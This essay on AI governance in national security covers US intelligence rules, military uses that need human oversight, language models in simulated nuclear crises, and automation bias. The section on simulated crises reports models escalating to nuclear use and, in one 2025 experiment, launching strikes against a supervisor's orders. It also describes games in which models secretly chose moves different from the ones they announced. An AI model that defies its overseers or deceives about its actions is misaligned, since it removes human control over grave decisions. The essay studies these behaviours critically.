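In 2020 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the American spy agencies, published its *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community*. Under its six principles, agencies should respect the law, be transparent and accountable, be objective and equitable, put people at the centre, keep their systems secure, and rely on good science. The principle about putting people at the centre calls for human judgment, especially where an action could deprive someone of constitutional rights. A separate framework contains questions for staff to ask about each system. The principles do not prohibit any specific use of AI, so two agencies could follow them sincerely and reach opposite decisions about the same program.

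President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) went further. The White House (2024) committed the government in that text to protecting human rights, civil rights, civil liberties, privacy and safety while it adopted AI. The detailed rules were in a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which prohibited agencies from using AI with the intent or purpose of doing nine things:

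| Prohibited use | Qualification |
|---|---|
| Profile, target or track people for exercising their legal rights | Only if this is the sole basis |
| Suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer | Only if unlawful |
| Disadvantage people for traits such as ethnicity, sex or religion | Only if unlawful |
| Detect or infer someone's emotional state | Unless there is a lawful and justified reason |
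| Infer religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation, politics and similar traits from biometric data | Only if the inference relies solely on such data |
| Estimate civilian casualties before a strike | Allowed after rigorous testing and with oversight by trained, responsible staff |
| Make the final decision on someone's immigration status | None |
| Issue intelligence reports based solely on AI | Allowed if the report adequately warns the reader |
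| Remove the human in the loop from presidential decisions on nuclear weapons | Covers actions critical to informing and executing those decisions |

Several of these rules added little to existing law, since agencies may not unlawfully suppress speech by any method. An official could also avoid the ban on tracking people for their political activity by finding a second reason to track them. The rules on biometrics and on AI-only reports were more useful, because staff could apply them without settling a constitutional question. For example, an analyst about to send a report written entirely by a model would know it needed a warning.

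The framework also listed "high-impact" uses, which agencies could pursue only with extra safeguards. One was classifying someone as a suspected terrorist where this could affect, for example, her liberty or ability to enter the United States. Another was using AI as the sole means of producing finished intelligence. Before such a use, an agency had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions, check whether it performed differently across demographic groups and train the operators. The agency was not supposed to use the system unless the benefits meaningfully outweighed the remaining risks.

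These safeguards could have caught the base-rate problem, because the assessment had to show an expected benefit and explain how the agency would measure errors and keep them reasonably low. But none of them required anyone to tell a person under suspicion that software had flagged her. The government's own employees had better protection. If AI informed a decision against one of them, such as denying access to classified information, the agency had to notify the employee as far as the law and agency rules allowed, and offer a way to appeal where practicable. An obvious reason for the difference is that telling a suspected spy would warn him, but that reason no longer applies once an agency has cleared someone and closed the case.

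Under the framework archived in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), an agency's chief AI officer could waive the safeguards but not the prohibitions. Each waiver lasted up to a year, and the officer could renew it. The officer had to justify it in writing and report it within three days to the head of the department and the president's national security adviser. The Pentagon and the intelligence community had to publish the number of waivers every year. The framework gave nobody a right to sue, so enforcement depended on officials holding one another to the rules.

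### What NSPM-11 removed and kept

President Trump's June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which appears to cover the whole framework, including the nine prohibitions, the list of high-impact uses and the limits on waivers. The 2020 principles may survive because they predate NSM-25 and NSPM-11 does not mention them, but the White House ordered intelligence agencies to bring all relevant policies into line with NSPM-11.

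On surveillance, NSPM-11's accountability clause prohibits national security agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful" activities, and their use of it must be consistent with civil liberties, the Constitution and privacy law. Commanders, directors and agency heads remain responsible for meeting these obligations, so an agency cannot blame the software or its supplier if it spies on someone illegally.

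The clause adds few limits, because it bars surveillance that was already unlawful. Cases are harder when the law is unclear or permits a practice that the 2024 rules restricted. Suppose an agency wants to buy location data and use software to estimate which phone owners are likely to become violent. The 2024 framework would have required tests and a risk assessment if the result could affect those people's liberty. Under NSPM-11, officials must decide whether the practice is lawful, and the clause contains no further test specific to surveillance.

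The administration argues that the earlier rules achieved too little to justify their demands on agencies. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* describes NSM-25 as an outdated document that burdened agencies with "ideological mandates", and calls civil liberties "non-negotiable". The memorandum also requires AI systems to be reliable and tested. The administration has a reasonable case, because the Constitution and the surveillance statutes still bind the agencies, and months of paperwork can keep a useful translation tool from an analyst who needs it. Making a named official responsible may also work better than a long checklist that nobody reads.

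The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, replies in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new memorandum gives agencies a goal but, unlike the old framework, no concrete steps for reaching it. EPIC also objects to the phrase "American citizens" in the passages on privacy, because constitutional and privacy protections also cover noncitizens in the United States. A presidential memorandum cannot take those protections away, but an official who reads only the memorandum might give too little weight to the rights of a student like Ibrahim, who was living in California on a visa.

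Other readers see more continuity. Small Wars Journal (2026), an online military publication, noted that the memorandum keeps its predecessor's language on human accountability and civil liberties while putting speed of adoption ahead of caution. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz) contains separate assessments by two former officials. Horowitz, who helped write the Pentagon's 2023 weapons directive, thinks the policy has changed less than the rhetoric suggests, but he doubts that people will trust this White House to carry it out. Vinh Nguyen, the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, the American counterpart of GCHQ, asks who decides which domestic surveillance is unlawful. That question became a public dispute when the AI company Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance.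 Nguyen wants Congress to write the prohibition into law.

Horowitz is right about the general principles, since both presidents made officials responsible for what AI does, but EPIC is right about the working rules. In 2025, an analyst could find out from the framework whether a report written entirely by a model needed a warning. NSPM-11 doesn't cover this, so she has to rely on the general standards for analysis and her agency's own rules.

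The memorandum gave the Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue a new policy on AI in national security systems. The policy should be as consistent as appropriate with the rules for civilian agencies, which require testing, impact assessments and a way to appeal for high-impact uses. If it follows those rules closely, it could restore much of what the framework required. No public version seems to have appeared, either of the policy or of the revised weapons directive due the same day. A classified annex was also due then, so a published policy might not contain all the rules.

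### A prohibition that an official can waive

The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, revised its AI directive. The new version took effect in September 2026 and also covers the department's intelligence offices and national security systems, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. The directive still bans using AI for improper large-scale monitoring or for predicting people's future behaviour, but the department's chief AI officer may now waive any of its requirements, including these bans.

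A waiver must be consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy, and the officer must consult relevant officials and document the reasons. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, told FedScoop that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". He objected that the officer needs no independent review from the privacy or civil-rights offices, does not have to notify Congress or the public, and can leave a waiver in force indefinitely. Under the 2024 framework, by contrast, waivers expired and agencies had to publish how many they had granted.

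The directive still forbids staff to rely solely on AI outputs for arrests, searches or denials of benefits, but it now specifies that using AI to translate or transcribe does not count as such reliance. This is sensible for routine letters, but a translation can be the only evidence against someone. In October 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian building worker after Facebook's software mistranslated his caption, "good morning" in Arabic, as "attack them" in Hebrew. An officer decided to arrest him with no other evidence, and Haaretz reported that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post first.

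Bowman also worries about a section that encourages the department's offices to share their AI models. One office may have reviewed a model's effect on privacy for one purpose, and another office may then use the model for a different one. A tool that finds forged customs documents with few errors could perform badly at judging which travellers are dangerous, partly because dangerous travellers are much rarer than forged documents.

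### The European exemptions

Europe has stricter general rules on AI, but they mostly exempt national security. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to systems that are placed on the market or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public agency or a private company operates them. Police who run live face recognition on street cameras to find a robber have to comply with the Act's restrictions, but an intelligence agency that uses the same cameras and software only for national security does not. If anyone also uses the system for ordinary policing, even temporarily, the Act covers that use.

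The Council of Europe, the 46-member organisation to which the European Court of Human Rights belongs, opened its own convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention does not cover national defence. States also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, but those activities must still comply with international law, including human-rights law, and respect democratic institutions.

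Governments defend the exemptions by arguing that national security is their own responsibility and that public registers of AI systems would help spies and terrorists. That is a good reason to keep some details secret, but not to exempt intelligence agencies from the duty to test their systems for errors. They could run the tests in secret and report the results to an inspector with security clearance.

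People under surveillance in Europe therefore depend mainly on national law and the older human-rights treaty that the court applied in *Big Brother Watch*. In Britain, someone who suspects that an agency has spied on her can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a special court that can examine secret files. She can do so without first proving that the agency spied on her, an option the American plaintiffs in *Clapper* lacked. The judges in Strasbourg accepted that such a remedy can be effective even if the agency never notifies the people it watches. If the tribunal finds nothing unlawful, it normally tells her only that it has not ruled in her favour, so she still won't know whether the agency spied on her.

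## How the need for human decision changes with the use

People disagree about whether one standard of human decision should apply to all military AI or whether it should change with the use, because the uses differ so much. For example, a ship's crew knows within seconds whether its gun has hit an incoming missile, but a traveller whom software wrongly flags may never find out.

A single standard has practical advantages. Soldiers can remember one rule, and outsiders can more easily tell whether an army follows it. If the rule varies, an army has a reason to put each new system in the most lenient category. A system can also change category without anyone modifying it, for example when a ship's crew aims a missile-defence gun at people ashore.

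No single rule suits both a ship's missile defence and a drone over a town. The ICRC wants a treaty on autonomous weapons and the US government does not. Both call for more human involvement in some uses than in others, but they disagree about which differences between uses should matter.

The nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues suggests that the public sharply distinguishes only one use of AI, the fully autonomous lethal system. Respondents who approved of one of the other uses tended to approve of the rest. This supports treating autonomous killing as a special case but gives little guidance on other uses.

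### What makes one use different from another

The more harm a mistake could do, the more time and staff should go into preventing it. Whether the mistake can be undone affects when a person needs to check for it. If software sends a crate of boots to the wrong base, someone can send it back, so checking a sample of orders afterwards may be enough. Nobody can reverse a death, so a person has to catch a lethal error before the weapon fires.

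A person needs time to notice what the machine proposes, compare it with other information and act. If she has only three seconds and her approval is required, either the weapon will not fire in time or she will learn to approve by reflex. The source of the time pressure also matters, because a crew cannot slow down an incoming missile, but a headquarters that wants 200 strikes a day instead of 50 can relax the deadline it created.

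When an attack leaves no time for a person to make decisions, they have to be made beforehand. This works best where the situation changes little between the decision and the attack. A stretch of sea that is empty at noon will probably still be empty ten minutes later, but an empty market street may not be.

The need for human oversight also depends on the target. A missile has nobody aboard, whereas a soldier can surrender while the weapon is on its way. But many objects have crews, so it is more useful to ask whether anyone could be in or near the target than whether the target is a person or an object.

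People can correct only the errors they notice. An operator who sees a gun turning towards a friendly helicopter can stop it, and engineers can study the recording. Where errors stay hidden, as they often do in surveillance, somebody has to search for them as well as watch the system.

### Ship and missile defence

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun on American and allied warships. It fires up to 75 rounds a second at missiles within roughly 1.5 kilometres, which a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers in five seconds. In automatic mode, the gun searches for targets, tracks them and fires by itself. The crew can do little during the attack except stop the gun, so it makes its useful decisions earlier, when it chooses whether to switch the gun to automatic and checks whether friendly aircraft are close.

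Keeping the gun on standby is also dangerous. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. The ship's Phalanx gun was on standby, so it could not stop them, and 37 sailors died. Nobody can know whether it would have stopped them if it had been active.

The Aegis combat system connects a warship's radar to long-range missiles. The crew may have minutes rather than seconds to decide, but airliners may also be within range. Crews can set rules in advance for which aircraft and missiles the system may engage, based on features such as speed, height and direction, and can choose whether an operator must approve each shot. Automatic firing makes sense in open water under a mass missile attack, but near a busy air route it could kill hundreds of passengers, and the crew usually has time to check. Human approval doesn't remove the danger, since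 air-defence crews have shot down friendly and civilian aircraft by mistake.

Israel's Iron Dome protects towns from rockets. Its software predicts where each rocket will land and normally ignores those heading for open ground, which saves interceptors. Residents of Sderot, close to Gaza, have about 15 seconds to reach shelter, so the crew has no time to study each rocket. The crew can still decide in advance which areas to protect, and can hold fire when friendly aircraft are nearby. Few people object to this degree of automation, because the target is an unmanned object that is about to hit something.

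### A loitering munition over a town

A loitering munition can circle for half an hour or more, so lack of time is rarely a good reason to let it strike without human approval. Jamming is a better reason, because it can cut the radio link to the operator. CSIS analysts estimate that drones carry out about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, so an army whose radio links fail can lose much of its firepower.

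But the town is just as hard to predict after the munition loses its link. A lorry that was carrying shells at launch may be carrying wounded people when the munition reaches it, and without the link no one can see the change through the munition's camera. The attack also destroys the camera, so the army may never learn whom it killed.

A person should therefore see the target shortly before the strike and be able to call it off. If the link fails, the munition should return or come down somewhere harmless. The army will lose munitions and miss targets as a result, and some of those targets will go on to kill its soldiers. A commander could reasonably allow the same munition more autonomy over a trench line that civilians left months ago, because she can predict much better what it will encounter there.

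### Cyber defence

Malicious software can spread through a network faster than an analyst can read the first alert, so a program that disconnects infected computers has to act by itself. If the program disconnects a healthy laptop, an analyst can reconnect the laptop an hour later, so reviewing the decision afterwards is usually enough. For machines that people cannot do without, such as a ship's radar or a hospital's monitors, someone has to list them beforehand and require human approval before the program disconnects them.

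A reversible mistake can still do serious damage if software makes it on many machines at once. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million machines had crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. An automated defence could fail in the same way, although AI did not cause this failure. People need to be able to limit how many machines the software can change at once, and to restore those machines without relying on a network the software has shut down.

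Retaliating against a cyberattack needs human judgment more than blocking one does, because attackers often hide behind other people's computers. Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor, told *Wired* in 2014 that the National Security Agency was developing a program called MonsterMind, which could block attacks and retaliate without human involvement. He worried that someone in China could make an attack look Russian and that the program would then hit a Russian hospital. His account remains unconfirmed, but the risk of retaliating against the wrong target is real. Blocking the attack already protects the network, so a person can usually take the time to find out who was responsible before anyone retaliates. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons excludes cyber weapons, so it does not settle whether a person must approve retaliation.

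### Logistics

Logistics usually needs the least oversight. If software predicts that an engine will fail, a mechanic can inspect the engine, and a false alarm wastes only a few hours of work.

Even so, the mechanic needs the authority to disagree with the system. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office reported that the F-35 fighter's logistics system had missing or incorrect records. As a result, it signalled that squadrons should ground aircraft that maintenance staff knew were safe. Squadron leaders sometimes flew them anyway. This kept useful aircraft flying, but people who often have to ignore false warnings may also ignore a true one, so somebody has to correct the records too.

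The risks are greater when supplies run short or the cargo is a person. A program that divides blood or artillery shells among units can cause deaths that nobody connects with it, because the unit that goes without knows only that nothing arrived. The CSIS analysts also list casualty evacuation among the jobs that unmanned vehicles now do in Ukraine, and a wrong turn during an evacuation could kill the patient. The label "logistics" is therefore not enough to decide how much oversight a system needs.

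The table compares these uses and adds nuclear launch, where a mistake would do the most harm.

| Use | Target | Worst likely mistake | Time to decide | Surroundings | Do errors show? | What the human must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | Incoming missiles | Hitting a friendly aircraft | Seconds | Usually open sea | At once | Choose when to allow automatic fire, and stop it |
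| Aegis | Missiles and aircraft | Shooting down an airliner | Seconds to minutes | Sea, sometimes near air routes | Often only after impact | Set the rules for the local air traffic, and check doubtful aircraft before firing |
| Iron Dome | Rockets | Missing a rocket or hitting an aircraft | Seconds | Towns, with a narrow type of target | Within minutes | Choose the protected areas, and hold fire for friendly aircraft |
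| Loitering munition over a town | Vehicles or people | Killing civilians | Usually minutes | Change constantly | Often not | See and understand the target just before the strike, and abort |
| Cyber defence on one's own network | Computers | Shutting down an essential service | Seconds or less | Partly known | Usually | Exempt essential machines, limit the scale and restore service |
| Cyber retaliation | Other people's computers | Harming an innocent third party | Usually hours or more | Largely unknown | Often not | Establish who attacked, and approve the response |
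| Logistics | None | Leaving a unit without vital supplies | Hours to days | Fairly stable | Sometimes late | Check the stock, overrule the plan and correct the data |
| Nuclear launch | Forces, bases or cities | Starting a nuclear war | Minutes if leaders act on a warning | Confused and without precedent | Too late | Doubt the warning, wait, and refuse to launch |

### When speed and gravity conflict

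Some of the uses that leave the least time for a human decision could also do the most harm. A standard will fail if it considers only the lack of time, which is a reason to automate, or only the severity of a mistake, which is a reason to require a person to decide.

One way to resolve the conflict is to compare the harm from a delay with the harm from a wrong action. A warship's crew that waits may lose the ship within seconds, while a mistaken shot over empty sea will probably only waste ammunition, so the crew has good reason to let the gun fire on its own. Near an air route, a mistaken shot could be as deadly as a missile that gets through, so the crew should check the target first, even at more risk to the ship.

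A nuclear launch has the opposite balance. Land-based missiles take about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and after the warning and the briefings a president might have ten minutes or less to decide. Launching on a false warning could kill millions of people. But waiting need not leave the country defenceless, because submarines at sea could still retaliate after an attack. The deadline comes largely from the wish to launch land-based missiles before the enemy destroys them, so a government can reduce the pressure by planning not to depend on those missiles.

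A state can decide in advance how to respond to a nuclear attack without automating the response, as Britain does. Its nuclear weapons are all on submarines, and each prime minister writes letters telling the commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government, so one person has considered the order and another must carry it out.

This reasoning applies less well to a state whose weapons might not survive a first strike. A North Korean law of 2022 provides for an "automatic" and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command system. "Automatic" may mean that officers would follow a prepared plan, and the law does not specify that a computer would launch the missiles. Still, a government that fears losing its weapons or command system in the first minutes of an attack has a stronger reason than Britain to remove the delay of a human decision.

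### What the nuclear states have promised

At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the two countries' first joint statement of this kind. It matters politically because China had not joined the United States, Britain and France when they made a similar commitment in 2022. But the statement is not a treaty, and neither side can inspect the other's command software to check compliance.

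*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) counts seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including Russia, India and Pakistan, as having promised human control in some form. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, and a promise about launching them would imply that it does.

The 2022 commitment covers every action "critical to informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use, including some of the work done before a leader decides. The Lima statement refers only to the decision itself, so a country could keep that promise while software detected the attack, selected the targets and recommended the response, as long as a president gave the order.

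In December 2024, Congress included a policy on AI and nuclear safeguards in the annual defence act. Under the policy, the use of AI should not compromise those safeguards, including the working of the weapons, checks that an order is genuine, and "the principle of requiring positive human actions" when forces carry out a president's decision. Because the policy is in a statute, President Trump could not rescind it together with Biden's 2024 AI framework. But the law only states a policy, with no penalty, and it does not mention warning data, target planning or advice.

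Those three subjects are where AI is most likely to influence a nuclear decision that a person formally makes. Military staff plan targets long before a crisis. In a crisis, a president would choose from the options they had prepared and would have no time to ask why a plan included a particular command post near a city. If software had proposed the targets or estimated the deaths, the president could approve its mistake without knowing it had been used. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a Senate bill would prohibit AI from deciding on a nuclear launch but not from helping with nuclear targeting.

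### The false alarm of 1983

The importance of warning data became clear on the night of 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre south of Moscow when the computer reported an American missile launch, and then four more. The system rated the warning as highly reliable, but Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm.

He had reasons to doubt the warning. He expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. The satellite system was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Even so, he later said he had been far from certain. Investigators concluded that the satellites had misidentified sunlight reflecting off high clouds as rocket flames.

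Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and senior leaders might also have doubted the warning if he had passed it on, so his story does not prove that one man prevented a nuclear war. It does show that, to question a machine's warning, a person needs to know how an attack ought to look and have another source to compare, as Petrov did. If software had combined satellite and radar data into a single score of 97 per cent, he would have had less to compare. Better software might also have recognised the reflections, so the case is a stronger argument for keeping the sources separate and visible than for rejecting AI in early warning.

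### Language models in simulated crises

Advice is harder to test than warning data, because nobody knows the right response to most crises. Researchers have instead put language models in charge of fictional countries and recorded what the models did.

In the best-known early experiment, published in 2024 as *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including versions of GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. In each game, one model played all eight countries for 14 turns, choosing among actions that ranged from trade agreements to nuclear attack. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that every model escalated at the start by a statistically significant amount. It also reports that peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models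 produced rare outbursts of violence, some of them nuclear. Jensen and colleagues add that the escalation came suddenly and followed no reliable pattern.

The concern persists with newer models. The arms-control paper also describes a 2025 experiment with 12 models, including Claude 3.5 and OpenAI's o1, in which some models launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Better reasoning did not reduce the risk.

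Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran longer crises in which the models faced an opponent. In *AI Arms and Influence*, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

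Nuclear threats were almost universal, and at least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. The table gives the share of each model's appearances in which it reached a given level.

| Model | Nuclear threats or signals | Battlefield nuclear use | Threat of a strategic strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
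| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model appeared 14 times, counting both sides of the game against itself, so the last column represents one war for Gemini and two for GPT-5.2. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. The threats seldom worked. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated 25 per cent of the time, falling to 18 per cent once either side had used a battlefield weapon.

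GPT-5.2 escalated further when it faced a deadline, and it was also more willing to use nuclear weapons. It used battlefield nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances in games without a deadline and in all eight in games with a deadline. An officer who had tested the model only without deadlines would have thought it restrained. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

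### Do the games measure the models?

Several features of Payne's design may have increased the escalation in his results. A post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, examines the random accidents that he added to represent the confusion of war. When a side took a nuclear-level action, the game had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with another, always one to three steps more severe. These accidents happened 46 times and caused both of the all-out wars attributed to GPT-5.2, which had chosen lesser actions. Payne also reports that accidents caused these wars, but he counts them as GPT-5.2's in his table. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately.

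King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives 95 per cent as both the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals and the share with battlefield nuclear use. These figures are easy to misread as shares of decisions. By the forum post's count, even the most aggressive model chose battlefield nuclear use or worse in no more than 11 per cent of its actions. Headlines such as Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) suggest a much stronger preference.

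In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, Dustin League and William Dawson (2026) of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory question whether the aggression comes from the models at all. They describe a simulated border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, both played by AI. The players could write their own moves and set their own aims. They avoided war, and did so again when Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the analysts told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

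League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the goal from the effect of a fixed menu of moves. Other writers attribute the escalation to training texts full of Cold War strategy. League and Dawson propose running several hundred games with one model, changing only the goals and the form of the moves, which would be an inexpensive way to find out. Even if goals explain most of the escalation, armed forces should not feel reassured, because a real government in a crisis has goals and its staff would include them in the prompt.

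Another experiment shows how much the set-up matters. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models for a single move in an imaginary board game in which a nuclear strike guaranteed victory and the opponent could not retaliate. GPT-5.2 launched in 93 to 100 per cent of the runs, although it had never deliberately chosen all-out war against the nuclear-armed opponents in Payne's study. The difference may only mean that the model understood it was playing a game it could safely win.

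Touchent's main finding is that the language a model works in can affect whether it launches. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of runs in English but only 17 per cent in Japanese. An instruction to reason in Japanese reduced launches even when the rest of the prompt was in English. Five models showed no such effect, and changing the language could also make a model more aggressive. When its side was already winning, Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53 per cent of runs in English, 13 per cent in Japanese and 100 per cent in French. Two allied headquarters could therefore get opposite advice from the same model because their staffs work in different languages.

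### How stable is the advice?

Jensen and colleagues replaced the long games with short questions, which makes their results easier to compare. Experts wrote 151 scenarios on nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied the country and the wording to produce 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt to eight models five times, for about 380,000 answers.

The models recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of the answers about escalation. They recommended nuclear threats more often, from 8 per cent of the time for Baidu's ERNIE to 22 per cent for the Chinese model GLM. The gap between these results and Payne's far more severe one is smaller than it looks, because an average game in Payne's study involved about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, somebody would use a nuclear weapon in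 nearly half the games. Decisions in a real crisis are not independent, but a small risk in each piece of advice can still become a large one if leaders keep asking for advice.

Repeating a question often changed the answer. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. On 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and something milder in others. Gemini gave the most consistent answers but also recommended nuclear use most often.

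The country being advised mattered more than the wording. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea and in about 10 per cent when they advised the United States. The gap may reflect real differences in nuclear doctrine, since a quarter of the answers in a small sample with China as the acting state mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. It may also reflect stereotypes in the training data. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, and it has no answers from human experts for comparison.

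In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that did not include nuclear options. They found that the models could respond more aggressively than the experts. The models they used are now old, and multiple-choice questions leave out much of what a real adviser would do, such as asking for more information. In a small follow-up, Jensen and colleagues let the models reject the listed options. The models did so in 12 of 64 answers on escalation, mostly to combine options or attach conditions.

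A staff officer might ask a language model once, receive a confident recommendation to threaten a strike, and include it in the president's briefing. This danger is more realistic than a model being allowed to launch nuclear weapons, which none of these researchers proposes. Asking the model five times might have revealed that its recommendations varied, but the president would see only one and might have ten minutes to respond to it.

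## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's errors

The Pentagon's weapons directive, the ICRC's proposal and the rules for intelligence reports all rely on a person to step in when the machine is wrong. A president who has ten minutes to question a recommendation is an extreme case. Much of the value of these safeguards depends on how often people notice the machine's errors.

A reviewer can accept a wrong output (automation bias) or reject a correct one because she distrusts machines (algorithm aversion). An army that worried only about automation bias might teach its officers to ignore good warnings.

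### An experiment with 9,000 people

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) had about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, try to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, and participants could keep or change their original answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether they described it as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

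As people's knowledge and experience of AI increased, their reliance on the AI rose and then fell. Those with the least background changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and dropped to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. A one-day introduction to AI might therefore make an operator rely on it more.

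These percentages count every change of mind, whether or not it was a mistake. The average participant identified 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, slightly more than the 2.5 expected from guessing, and people who cannot do a task have good reason to take advice. Knowledge of AI seemed to help people choose which advice to take. Among those who had done badly on the practice aircraft, about half of the relevant changes were right for people who knew least about AI, compared with nearly 70 per cent for people who knew most.

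### West Point cadets

Soldiers might do better than the public because they train for such decisions, or worse because they learn to trust their equipment. To find out, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier 2022 survey who had attended university and, like the cadets, were about 22 on average.

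The comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could work out the answer by checking the picture against a guide. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer about 8.3 per cent of the time and members of the public about 18.2 per cent, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that military training was the cause. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and AI became much more familiar in the three years between the surveys. The cadets were also far better at the task, getting 77 per cent of practice answers right against 52 per cent for the public, and a statistical adjustment may not fully account for that advantage. No serving officers took part.

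The design also made review easier than it often is in practice, because participants committed to an answer before seeing the AI's. An operator whose screen already labels a dot as a missile has no earlier judgment of her own to compare with the label.

Both groups reportedly refused correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make algorithm aversion the bigger problem, but that figure is doubtful. Kahn and colleagues describe these as trials in which the AI contradicted the participant. Yet their count for the cadets, 516, is close to the expected total of all easy rounds with AI advice, about 519 (236 cadets with five easy rounds each, 44 per cent of them with AI advice). They also treat anyone who did not switch answers as having rejected the advice. Many of these "refusals" may therefore come from cadets who had already given the right answer. For the same reason, the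 true rates of following wrong advice may be higher than reported, since the total may include people who had made the AI's mistake before they saw its advice.

Reviewers can become worse at catching a machine's errors as the machine improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. An operator who has seen the machine be right 500 times in a row has had little practice at finding mistakes and little reason to expect one.

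### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system faced a similar task with real aircraft. On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, the battery had mistaken the aircraft for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars.

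Patriot's computer classified objects partly by their flight path and partly by whether they answered an electronic "friend or foe" query. The Tornado did not answer, probably because of a power failure its crew had not noticed, FlightGlobal reported. Its descent towards the airfield also matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The British board of inquiry, quoted in the forum thread *Gulf Tornado BOI Published* (2004), criticised these criteria as much too broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just the known Iraqi threat.

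The Patriot crew therefore saw what looked like a missile coming towards them. They were newly trained, and vital parts of their communications equipment were still on the way to the Gulf, according to another FlightGlobal report, so they could not easily check with anyone else. The Tornado was about 16 miles away, or one minute's flying time, when their missile hit it, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. If the Tornado had been a missile, waiting another minute for a second opinion could have killed them.

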